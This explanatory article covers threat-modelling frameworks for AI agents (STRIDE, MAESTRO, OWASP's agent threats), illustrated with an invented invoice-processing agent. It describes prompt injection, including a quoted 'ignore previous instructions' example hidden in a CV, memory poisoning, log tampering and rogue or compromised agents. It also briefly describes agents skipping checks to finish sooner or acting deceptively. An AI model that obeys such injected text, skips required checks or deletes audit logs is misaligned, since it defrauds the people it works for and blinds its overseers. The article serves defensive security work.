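# Threat taxonomies for AI agents and multi-agent applications

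## What AI agents are and what a threat taxonomy does

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as email, a database or a payment service. A threat taxonomy is an organised list of the ways attackers can harm a kind of system, or of the ways it can fail without an attacker. A threat model covers one particular system, listing what can go wrong and what the system's owners do about each danger. Since February 2025, security organisations, technology companies, academics and governments have published taxonomies for agents, which overlap considerably but differ.

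Agents need this separate attention because they act. An agent with a false statement in its plan can make a payment based on it before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's user reads the statement first and has a chance to reject it.

### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical company, the accounts department uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent handles 40 invoices each working day from a shared mailbox. It can read and send email, query purchase orders, edit supplier records and make payments. Only payments above €2,000 need a clerk's approval. The agent keeps notes on suppliers from one invoice to the next, and a second agent checks bank details.

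The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight parts of an agent: the model, its instructions, its memory, its planning and reasoning, its tools, the protocols that connect it to tools and other agents, the controls on it, and the logs. Processing a single invoice involves nearly all of them.

Suppose a supplier emails a bill for €1,450. The application, which is the ordinary software around the model, combines the company's standing instructions, the text of the email and its attachment, the agent's notes on that supplier and a description of each tool into one long text, the prompt. The model generates a continuation of the prompt, in this case a request to look up the purchase order. The model cannot run that query itself, so the application runs it using the agent's key and adds the answer to the end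 of the prompt. The model then runs again on the longer text and generates the next step.

This cycle is called the planning loop. On the next pass, the model generates a request to check the bank details. The second agent, which has its own model and prompt, returns a text reply that is also added to the first agent's prompt. The details match, so the model generates a payment order. Since €1,450 is under the limit, the application pays without asking anyone. A payment of €2,600 would have waited for the clerk's approval. In two more passes, the application sends the supplier a confirmation and saves a note that this supplier bills monthly.

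Credentials are not a separate item among IMDA's eight parts, but they determine what a tool call can do. The agent's key to the payment system is a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), warns that such identities may lack the oversight that comes with a user's login session. The agent's key, for example, still works at night after a clerk has logged out and gone home.

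IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The invoice agent has a modest action-space of five tools, but it has nearly complete autonomy for amounts below €2,000. IMDA calls this arrangement "agent operates, human approves", meaning that a person steps in only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount.

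If the €2,000 ceiling exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model may fail to follow it, but nothing the model generates can change a ceiling that the payment system enforces. The two designs look the same in a product description, so a threat model has to record which one the company built.

The second agent makes this a small multi-agent system. The invoice agent calls the checker much as it would call a tool, an arrangement IMDA describes as the supervisor pattern. In other systems, agents work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output, or work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. Agents often communicate through two standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets them exchange messages and tasks with each other.

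### Prompt injection

An AI agent's prompt combines company instructions, a stranger's attachment, a database result, another agent's reply and older notes. This makes prompt injection possible, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, while in an indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads while working.

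*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the system. Similarly, an attacker needs only the mailbox address to attack the invoice agent by indirect injection. Direct injection would require someone who can write to the agent as its user, perhaps a dishonest employee.

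SQL injection is an older problem of a similar kind. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database can never treat the data as a command. David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

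Developers try to add the distinction afterwards by training models to give priority to the developer's instructions, marking outside content as data, and running detectors over incoming text. These measures make prompt injection less likely to work, and many injections fail. But the measures don't rule it out, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection, and David C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

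Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) describe the same weakness in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, writing that current models provide no rigorous separation between the parts of a prompt. They add that an agent's planning loop makes the problem worse, because every pass is another chance for hostile text to enter or for an earlier error to grow. Memory can also make an attack last, because a "fact" that the agent saves from a malicious document may steer an unrelated task weeks later.

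Anyone building a threat model should therefore assume that an injection will someday succeed, and consider what would happen then. David C suggests estimating the damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. In the invented company, a stranger could then rewrite supplier records and send payments of up to €2,000.

### Threats, vulnerabilities, failure modes and controls

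Taxonomies mix threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, and the oldest definitions still separate them well. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), a paper for Microsoft's product teams, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, malicious or not, that can have an undesirable effect on a system. A vulnerability is the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what a malicious person does to exploit it. For the invoice agent, the threat is that money goes to a fraudster's account. One vulnerability is that the agent can change a supplier's bank details because an email asks it to, and the attack is the fraudster's email requesting that change.

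A failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, whether or not an attacker caused it. In an example from Díaz and colleagues that involves no attacker, a user tells an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent sends confidential material to the wrong Mike. The invoice agent could likewise misread a decimal point and pay €1,900 for a €19 delivery.

A control is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less severe. IMDA names access controls, guardrails and human approvals as the three kinds that matter most for agents. Access controls limit what the agent can see and use, and guardrails monitor and constrain its behaviour. The clerk's signature is a human approval, but it is required only above €2,000 and so does not cover the €1,900 error.

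People define "threat" differently, which makes lists of threats harder to compare. Kohnfelder and Garg include accidents, while Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some security specialists use the word for the attacker. Two lists may therefore cover different dangers simply because their compilers meant different things by "threat".

### The four questions and STRIDE

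Threat modelling, the practice of producing and revising threat models, commonly follows four questions. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a joint statement by fifteen practitioners, they read:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, writes that the wording of the four questions developed between 2006 and 2014, and explains the choices behind it. The first question is meant to produce a shared picture of the system, often a data-flow diagram, though any sketch that everyone understands the same way will do. The second is deliberately broad, so that people look for problems instead of arguing over what counts as a threat. The third allows for responses other than repairs. The invented company could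 eliminate one danger by removing the agent's power to edit supplier records, mitigate it by requiring a phone call before any change of bank account, transfer part of the loss to an insurer, or accept small losses in exchange for speed.

Shostack's version of the fourth question is "Did we do a good job?" The Manifesto adds "enough" to help beginners. Shostack agrees that it helps them but thinks it draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

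A taxonomy is most useful at the second question, because it reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of. It can help again at the fourth, when a reviewer compares the finished threat model with a list that its writers did not use. The Threat Modeling Manifesto values finding and fixing design issues over "checkbox compliance". The same warning applies to taxonomies, since a team can tick every entry on a list that was wrong for its system.

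The best-known aid for answering the second question is STRIDE, six threat categories that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and the examples use the invented company.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using someone else's identity | A fraudster writes as a known supplier |
| Tampering | Changing data maliciously | Someone alters a supplier's bank details |
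| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | The clerk denies approving a payment, and no log settles it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not have it | An email shows one supplier another's prices |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its proper users | Thousands of junk invoices block the mailbox |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An outsider's email triggers a payment only staff may order |

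The 1999 STRIDE paper defines threats broadly enough to cover some attacks on AI agents, though OWASP holds that STRIDE and similar methods are rooted in traditional software vulnerabilities and need extending for AI. Kohnfelder and Garg counted "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly" as tampering, which covers an email that leads the agent to change a bank account. They counted a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user as elevation of privilege. Outside the six categories, they also warned about administrators who open documents from untrusted sources while holding full powers, which is close to what the invoice agent does 40 times a day.

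The categories can include agent threats, but they don't prompt reviewers to think of them. A reviewer who asks whether someone could tamper with the supplier records will probably check the database permissions and find them in order, but may never ask what happens when the agent reads the sentence "our bank details have changed".

### From lists for language models to lists for agents

Before there were threat lists for agents, security teams could use OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, first published in 2023 (an LLM is a large language model). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, goes through the 2025 edition. Most entries in that edition concern what goes into a model or what comes out. The first group covers prompt injection, poisoned data and models, compromised suppliers, and weaknesses in the stores from which a model retrieves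 documents. The second covers leaks of sensitive information and of system prompts, misinformation, and output that other software trusts without checking. Another entry covers runaway consumption of computing resources. Only excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, mainly concerns the actions a model takes.

That balance suited chatbots. Sotiropoulos describes how deployments then progressed to chatbots with access to company documents, single agents with memory and tools, groups of agents under a central agent, and finally agents that connect to other organisations' agents and tools over the internet. These deployments introduced lasting memory, credentials that pass from one agent to another, messages that agents act on, and more decisions than people can review. OWASP describes the resulting threats as either new or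 agentic variations of existing ones, so it remains unclear how many needed separate entries.

The first two frameworks for agents appeared in February 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO, a layer-by-layer method, and OWASP published the first version of its guide. Microsoft published a taxonomy of failure modes in April, and Google's paper followed in May. OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications and version 1.1 of the guide on 9 December 2025. Singapore's framework reached version 1.5 in May 2026.

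In August 2026, OWASP revised its older top-ten list for language models. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and prompt injection stayed first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the list on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to defend against it, so that few clear cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would also be low if attackers seldom used prompt injection.

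On 2 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that its generative AI project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard extends the project's guidance from describing risks and controls towards enforcing limits while an agent runs.

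## Mapping the system by layers with MAESTRO

A reviewer can learn what can go wrong from a threat list, but also needs to know where in the system to look. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a method for describing an AI agent as seven layers and then searching for threats within each layer and between layers. Ken Huang (2025), who co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's working groups on AI safety, introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. TROOPERS's *Every Component Passed Review* (2026), a security conference talk, uses five zones for the same purpose.

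### The case against older methods

Huang reviews six existing methods, including STRIDE, PASTA (which simulates attacks and ranks them by business impact) and LINDDUN (which covers privacy). Huang considers each a reasonable starting point but finds that none gives enough guidance on dangers specific to AI.

Some of those dangers come from autonomy. Nobody can fully predict what an agent will do, and its goals may stop matching its owner's, as with a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses. Others come from machine learning, because attackers can poison a model's training data, craft inputs that fool it, or copy it by sending it many queries. When several agents interact, they may collude or exploit one another's weaknesses. Further dangers come from opaque models, which can make the cause of an incident hard to find, and from agents' dependence on models, libraries and datasets from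 outside suppliers.

Huang bases the argument on descriptions of the older methods and does not report testing them on an agent. The argument against STRIDE is weaker than it looks, because poisoning training data is a kind of tampering, which STRIDE already covers.

Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, makes a more precise objection in *Taking Maestro in Stride*. STRIDE reviewers usually draw a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, then consider the threats that go with each type. An agent can be all four types at once. The invoice agent runs like a process, keeps notes like a data store, carries text from a stranger's attachment towards the payment system like a data flow, and writes to suppliers like an outside actor. A reviewer who labels it a process may consider only the threats to processes.

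In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider reports from reviews of company systems that architects who apply STRIDE to agents find familiar threats, such as someone spoofing a user's identity, but miss attacks that unfold over several steps.

### The seven layers

Huang numbers the layers from the model upwards. In the table below, the contents and threats follow Huang's descriptions, and the last column shows which parts of the invented company's system belong to each layer.

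| Layer | Contents | One threat | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI models at the core of the agent | A hidden trigger in the model sets off malicious behaviour | The models behind the invoice agent and the checking agent |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the pipelines that retrieve from them | Someone alters stored data, and the agent acts on it | Supplier records, purchase orders, the agent's notes |
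| 3. Agent frameworks | The software for building agents | A library contains malicious code | The application that assembles the prompt and runs the planning loop |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An intruder on one server moves on to others | The servers, and the keys stored on them |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, monitoring and logging | Logs expose sensitive information | Payment logs, which contain bank details |
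| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply across all the other layers | An attacker gets past an AI agent that does security work | The €2,000 ceiling, the clerk's approval, the checking agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The place where agents meet users, business applications and other agents | An attacker impersonates a legitimate agent | The mailbox, the clerk, the suppliers, the payment service |

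Huang calls the sixth layer vertical because it cuts across the others. All seven threats Huang lists there, including data poisoning and model theft, target AI agents that do security work. They apply to the checking agent but not to the payment ceiling, which is also a security control. A reviewer who relied on the list would therefore not ask who can change the €2,000 figure.

Some secondary accounts get this layer wrong. Kumar, in *MAESTRO*, has "orchestration" in its place, which would leave the clerk's approval without a home.

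### Working through the layers

Huang's method has six steps:

1. Break the system into components and assign them to layers, recording what each agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with.
2. Go through the threats for each layer and adapt them to the system.
3. Look for threats that arise from interactions between layers.
4. Assess how likely and how harmful each threat is.
5. Plan controls for the threats that matter most.
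6. Put the controls in place, watch for new threats and revise the model as the system changes.

A layered map should be most useful in the third step. In Huang's example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the container that an agent runs in (layer 4) and uses that access to put malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). The last part works only if the company retrains its model on its own data. Huang's other examples of cross-layer threats include a compromised library that affects everything built on it, privileges gained in one layer and used in another, data that leaks through a layer other than the one that holds it, and a misaligned goal that spreads from agent to agent.

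The invoice system also has a cross-layer threat. Suppose a fraudster sends a false invoice for €1,800 in a real supplier's name, with a different bank account. The checking agent would normally notice the mismatch. But the fraudster also sends 5,000 junk invoices in the same hour, which overload the server that both agents share (layer 4). The checking agent, a security control, does not reply in time (layer 6). The programmer had assumed that a missing reply meant no mismatch, so the application lets the invoice agent continue (layer 3), and the company pays the fraudster.

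Someone reviewing only the servers would probably treat the flood as a nuisance that delays payments for an afternoon. Testing the checking agent alone would show that it recognises false bank details. The easiest fix is in the application, which should hold a payment whenever the checking agent doesn't respond.

### OWASP's multi-agent guide

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies OWASP's list of agent threats to systems in which several agents work towards shared or separate goals. It looks for these threats in each layer of Huang's MAESTRO. Its three case studies are plausible scenarios rather than reports of incidents, and they cover an agent that processes expense claims, a framework for agents that trade on blockchains, and MCP.

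The expense case is the closest to the invoice system, and it has only one agent despite the guide's title. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*, part of an open playbook derived from the guide, works through a detailed version that involves no attacker. The company's policy requires receipts for expenses over $25. While reasoning about a claim, the model invents a rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt (layer 1). The application saves this reasoning, without marking the rule as invented, in a store that the agent later searches for policy (layer 2). An employee then claims $950 without a receipt. The agent searches for the policy, retrieves the invented rule and approves the claim with a tool it has permission to use (layer 3).

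According to the playbook, reviewers who examined one layer at a time would miss this. The model reviewer would note that models sometimes invent things. The data store reviewer would guard against outsiders but not consider that the model could supply false documents, and the tool reviewer would find every call correct.

That account of how separate reviews fail is fair, but it doesn't show that seven layers are needed to prevent the failure. An ordinary data-flow diagram would reveal the same problem if it included an arrow from the model's output back into the policy store, and MAESTRO makes a reviewer more likely to draw that arrow.

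Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies* lists further findings from the expense case. The agent may approve a receipt one day and flag the identical receipt on another, or apply an old policy because nobody updated the searchable copy. The playbook's code numbers for these findings may not match OWASP's, so a threat model should cite the findings by name.

### Comparison with STRIDE

Bishop Fox compares the two methods on an invented agent that books flights for a company's employees. In its simplest form, the agent only looks up approved airlines and travel profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE is enough for this version because ordinary software doing the same job would face much the same threats.

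Bishop Fox then gives the agent access to airlines' booking systems, company policies and the approval process, and goes through the seven layers. The threats it finds include a sentence planted in a company file that makes the agent favour one airline, and a reply from an airline's website containing an instruction to skip the approval step. A final version adds the people and organisations around the agent, and the boundaries between those the company trusts and those it does not. Here Bishop Fox finds threats that need no technical break-in. For example, an airline could move part of its price from the ticket into fees, so that the agent picks an expensive flight as the "cheapest".

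Bishop Fox concludes that reviewers will end up using STRIDE for the broad view and MAESTRO for the detail. That may be good advice, but the comparison does not show it, because Bishop Fox applied STRIDE to the simple agent and MAESTRO to the complicated one. The extra threats found with MAESTRO may come from the complicated agent's extra connections, and a reviewer applying STRIDE to that agent might have found many of them.

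The invoice system allows a small comparison of the two methods. Going through the layers leads a reviewer to the application's libraries, the bank details in the logs and the server that both agents share, none of which appeared in the six STRIDE examples for the same system. But two of those examples have no good match in Huang's lists. One is the clerk who denies approving a payment, since Huang's entry on repudiation covers agents that deny their actions. The other is the fraudster who writes as a known supplier, since Huang's entry on impersonation covers false agents. Both are ordinary ways to cheat an accounts department, and a reviewer who used only the layers could miss them.

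A third option is to extend STRIDE, so teams can keep a method they already know. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a threat-modelling platform that does this for agent applications.

### Whether MAESTRO finds more threats

The closest thing to a test comes from *Beyond the Mandate*, in which Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) studied version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for letting agents shop and pay on a user's behalf. They used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once on each deployment.

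STRIDE-GPT generated 124 threat scenarios. A second language model compared them with the catalogue, and the researchers checked every match it proposed. The scenarios fully covered 19 of the catalogue's 48 threats and partly covered 13. They missed the other 16, and two outside specialists judged all 16 to be valid and distinct. None of the scenarios described a threat missing from the catalogue.

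This favours MAESTRO, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers using MAESTRO had studied the protocol in depth and built a working version of it to attack, while STRIDE-GPT, an automated tool, had one attempt per deployment. That difference in effort could explain the 16 missed threats even if MAESTRO's layers made no difference. The pattern of misses also fits poorly with the idea that STRIDE lacks the right categories. STRIDE-GPT did worst on accountability failures, missing four of seven, although repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. A fairer trial would give similar teams the same system and the same number of hours, with a different method for each team.

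Experience with AI threat-modeling methods other than MAESTRO is a reason for caution. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods on a real company's system for reading customers' emails and PDF attachments and generating market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's top ten for language models. Two of the methods identified prompt injection, but none identified weaknesses in the supply chain or excessive agency, the danger of giving a model too much power. The researchers add that tests of such methods in real settings remain limited.

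The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes MAESTRO, reports better results from its own experience. Its *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes how the developers of a code scanner added the layers to their tool, which was based on a variant of STRIDE. The scanner had been flagging risky database queries without detecting that a language model had supplied the values in them, or that those values came from a user's unchecked input. Detecting this is useful, but extending the scanner to trace data through a model might have achieved it without the layers.

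### Problems in use

Huang's seven lists contain 50 threats, many of them general or repeated. Denial of service appears in four layers, and stealing a model appears in three. Several entries concern model training, which a company that rents its model cannot control. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues saw this problem when they compared three methods at a company that did not build its own models. Its developers rated one method, much of which dealt with attacks on models, lower than the other two for finding relevant threats.

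Prompt injection, by contrast, does not appear by name in any of the seven lists. Huang mentions it only later in the article, as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs. Someone modelling the invoice agent could read all 50 entries without considering an instruction hidden in an attachment, unless "agent goal manipulation" or "compromised RAG pipelines" brought it to mind (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds retrieved documents to a prompt). In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 more classes of threat, ten of which they consider entirely absent from the guide. In one, an agent meant to check work inherits the power to carry it out, as would happen if the bank-details checker received the invoice agent's payment key.

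One component can also belong to several layers. Aviv and colleagues place the shopping agent on six of the seven, all except evaluation and observability. Bishop Fox puts an agent with too much access to approval data in layer 6 in one place and layer 4 in another, while Huang lists the misuse of an agent's tools in layer 7. If different people are responsible for different layers, each may assume someone else has dealt with the agent's permissions. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* reduces the confusion by giving every component one primary layer. A team could also give each threat one primary layer, record it once, make one person responsible for it, and note the other layers it affects.

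Finally, the layers don't rank anything. Huang tells readers to assess likelihood and impact with a risk matrix but does not supply one. Aviv and colleagues used a separate scheme, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines two scores out of ten. The first is a standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, CVSS. The second, AARS, adds up ten features of the agent that can make an attack worse, such as its autonomy, memory and use of tools, each counting 0, 0.5 or 1. For attacks that researchers have demonstrated but not seen in live systems, and with no controls in place, the formula is:

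AIVSS = 0.97 × (CVSS + AARS) / 2

Planting hostile text in what the shopping agent reads before a purchase scores 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for the agent's features, for an overall score of 7.2. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and only eight of the 48 threats reached that band in any deployment. Eight outside raters scored a sample of 25 threats, and their answers gave the same band as the original scoring in 111 of 120 ratings. So people can apply the scheme consistently, but this does not show that the highest-scoring threats cause the most harm.

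The hypothetical company needs a ranking of this kind because its list of threats would otherwise give a stolen copy of the model the same weight as a false payment.

### Version 2

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review on 22 June 2026, has ten layers instead of seven. It was still marked as under review in late September. A companion paper, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), sets out the architecture behind it and groups the layers into three domains:

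- infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge (layers 1 to 3)
- agency, environment and execution (layers 4 to 7)
- governance and accountability (layers 8 to 10)

Layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management now cut across the system. In the first version, only security and compliance did. Monitoring was one layer in the stack, and attacks on an agent's identity were listed under the agent ecosystem. In its summary, the Alliance does not say what was wrong with the old structure, but the change suggests it found these concerns too widespread to confine to one place. That would fit the trouble Bishop Fox had in placing an agent's excessive permissions.

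The summary also compares a compromised agent to an insider with legitimate credentials. Bishop Fox reports that some organisations already start their threat models from that assumption. This is much like David C's advice on prompt injection, which is to imagine that the attacker can use the agent's tools.

Published work still mostly uses the original seven layers. OWASP's guide and Bishop Fox's comparison use them, as did Aviv and colleagues in August 2026, two months after the new version appeared. A threat model should state which version it follows because the layer numbers have changed meaning. Layer 4 was infrastructure in the first version but belongs to the domain of agency, environment and execution in the second.

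## Listing threats with the OWASP guide and top ten

After mapping an agent's parts, a reviewer writes down what could go wrong with them, and two OWASP lists can help. The guide *Agentic AI* contains 17 threats, coded T1 to T17. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications uses the codes ASI01 to ASI10. ASI stands for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced both lists.

### Six questions and seventeen threats

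The guide follows no particular threat-modelling method. OWASP argues that methods can put newcomers off, and that MAESTRO also covers ordinary software and machine-learning threats, which OWASP leaves to its other lists. Instead, a reviewer answers six yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the agent work out for itself the steps needed to reach its goals?
2. Does it rely on stored memory to make decisions?
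3. Does it act through tools, system commands or connections to other software?
4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services?
5. Does the agent need people to take part in order to reach its goals or work properly?
6. Does the system rely on several agents that interact?

Each yes brings in a group of threats.

| Question | Threat | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects what the agent is trying to achieve |
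| | T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent pursues its goal by harmful or deceptive means |
| | T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or why |
| 2. Memory | T1 Memory Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in what the agent stores |
| | T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | A model's false statement spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
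| 3. Tools | T2 Tool Misuse | An attacker gets the agent to do harm with tools it may use |
| | T3 Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions |
| | T4 Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services |
| | T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets the agent to write or run malicious code (RCE is remote code execution) |
| | T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP or A2A |
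| | T17 Supply Chain Compromise | A model, library or tool from outside is malicious or vulnerable |
| 4. Authentication | T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or a user |
| 5. People | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | Too many requests wear reviewers down until they approve carelessly |
| | T15 Human Manipulation | An attacker misleads someone through an agent that person trusts |
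| 6. Several agents | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker inserts false information into agents' messages |
| | T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system |
| | T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | An attacker exploits delegation and trust between agents |

Version 1.1 added T16 and T17. T17 is a supply-chain threat, but in one passage, apparently left over from the first version, OWASP still writes that it has introduced no new threats of this kind.

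A reviewer who answers no to a question should still glance at the threats under it. For example, untraceability (T8) comes under planning, so a reviewer would skip it for a program that follows a fixed sequence of steps, even though the owners of such a program need good logs too.

The entries also overlap. OWASP mentions "agent hijacking" under both tool misuse and goal manipulation. In this attack, hostile data leads an agent to take unintended actions. In the summary table, T7 arises without direct malicious input, but in the longer description attackers can cause it through prompt injection. A team needs to cover both cases, because looking only for attackers will not find an agent that skips a check to finish sooner.

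The scenarios help with such doubtful cases. OWASP gives two to six for each threat, and they are usually more concrete than the definitions. Under tool misuse, for instance, an attacker tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one.

### The invoice agent's answers

For the invoice agent, the answer to every question is yes, so all 17 threats stay on the list. The agent chooses its own next step, keeps notes on suppliers, uses five tools, holds a key to the payment system, refers payments above €2,000 to a clerk and relies on a second agent to check bank details.

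Most useful agents will get a similar result. An agent that does office work nearly always plans, remembers things, uses tools and holds credentials, so the first four questions seldom rule out any threats. The reviewer has to compare each threat's definition with the system to decide which ones apply.

The invoice agent has no tool that runs code, so the reviewer can set T11 aside until the company adds one. T16 depends on whether the company connects its tools through MCP or its agents through A2A, so the reviewer has to ask the developers.

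The other 15 threats all have a plausible form in this system:

- **Planning.** Hidden text in an attachment makes the agent treat a false invoice as its most urgent task (T6). The agent skips the bank check because it has instructions to clear the mailbox by five o'clock (T7). After a wrong payment, nobody can tell which email led to it (T8).
- **Memory.** A fraudster's email leaves a note that a supplier has changed banks (T1). The agent misreads one supplier's payment terms, saves the mistake and applies it to every later invoice (T5).
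- **Tools.** The agent uses its permission to edit supplier records to enter a fraudster's account number (T2). Its payment key also allows refunds, which nobody intended (T3). Junk invoices swamp the server (T4). A library in the application contains a backdoor (T17).
- **Authentication.** Someone copies the agent's key and makes payments directly, without going through the agent or its guardrails (T9).
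- **People.** A hundred invoices for €2,010 arrive in one afternoon, and the clerk stops reading them (T10). The agent's summary shows the clerk a fraudster's account as the supplier's own (T15).
- **Several agents.** A false "details match" message reaches the invoice agent (T12). An attacker takes over the checking agent, which then approves everything (T13). A fraudster persuades each agent that the other has already verified a new account (T14).

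In the guide, OWASP analyzes a similar system, an agent that processes employees' expense claims, and lists nine threats: T1, T2, T3, T6, T7, T8, T10, T12 and T13. OWASP oddly leaves out T5, even though the invented receipt rule in its multi-agent guide is a clear example of a false statement spreading through memory. A team with an expense agent should therefore check all 17 threats itself instead of copying the nine.

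### Resource overload (T4)

Flooding a service with requests is an old attack, but it takes less effort when the service uses agents. OWASP points out that agents schedule and run tasks without direct supervision, start further processes and call on other agents, so a single message can set off a lot of work.

An ordinary invoice takes the invoice agent five passes of its planning loop and the checking agent at least one, so 40 invoices a day need about 240 model runs. If a fraudster sends 5,000 junk invoices, and each gets only a purchase-order lookup and a rejection, the company still pays for 10,000 model runs.

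OWASP's scenarios include inputs that need unusually heavy analysis, requests that make many agents work at once, and a flood of calls that uses up the agent's quota with an outside service. These attacks may do more than add delay and cost. In OWASP's smart-home example, an attacker sends a stream of false motion alerts to an agent that monitors security cameras, so the agent is slow to analyse a real intrusion. The invoice system has the same weakness if the application treats a late reply from the checking agent as approval.

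OWASP recommends rate limits, quotas, and automatic suspension of processes that use too many resources. It also recommends tracking total use across all agents, since several agents can overload a shared server while each stays within its own limit. But an attacker who can trigger a suspension can stop the company paying its suppliers. Limiting each sender would do less damage than limiting the whole mailbox, but an attacker with many addresses could get around a per-sender limit.

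### Untraceability (T8)

An agent's actions are untraceable when the logs are incomplete or nobody can reconstruct the decision behind an action. Suppose the company discovers in June that it paid €1,450 to a fraudster in March. The payment system's log shows a payment made with the agent's key. But the agent could have followed an instruction in an email, relied on a false note, received a wrong answer from the checking agent or misread the invoice. To find out which, the company needs the complete prompt for each pass, with the notes as they stood in March, the checking agent's reply and the exact tool calls.

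Attackers can also tamper with logs. In OWASP's expense example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a logging agent delete records of fraudulent transactions. The simplest protection is to have ordinary software write the logs and give no agent permission to change them.

OWASP recommends immutable, cryptographically signed logs, a record of every time a person overrides the agent, and an alert when the system approves something it had earlier refused. A signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't help if the application never wrote the entry. The model's explanation of a payment may be wrong, so it is weaker evidence than the prompt and the tool calls.

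Untraceability makes other threats harder to notice and to prevent from recurring. It rarely costs money by itself, so a team that ranks threats by direct loss will tend to put it near the bottom. A regulated company has a further reason to rank it higher, since incomplete records can leave the company unable to show that it followed the rules.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) describes the top ten as a "clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents. The meanings in the table below draw on Sotiropoulos's talk and on OWASP's definitions as quoted by Chris Hughes, a member of the expert review board. The last column lists the threats in the guide whose definitions are closest, though the matches are approximate.

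| Entry | Meaning | Nearest threats in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe or unintended way | T2, part of T4 |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | An attacker gains access through inherited or delegated authority | T3, T9, T14 |
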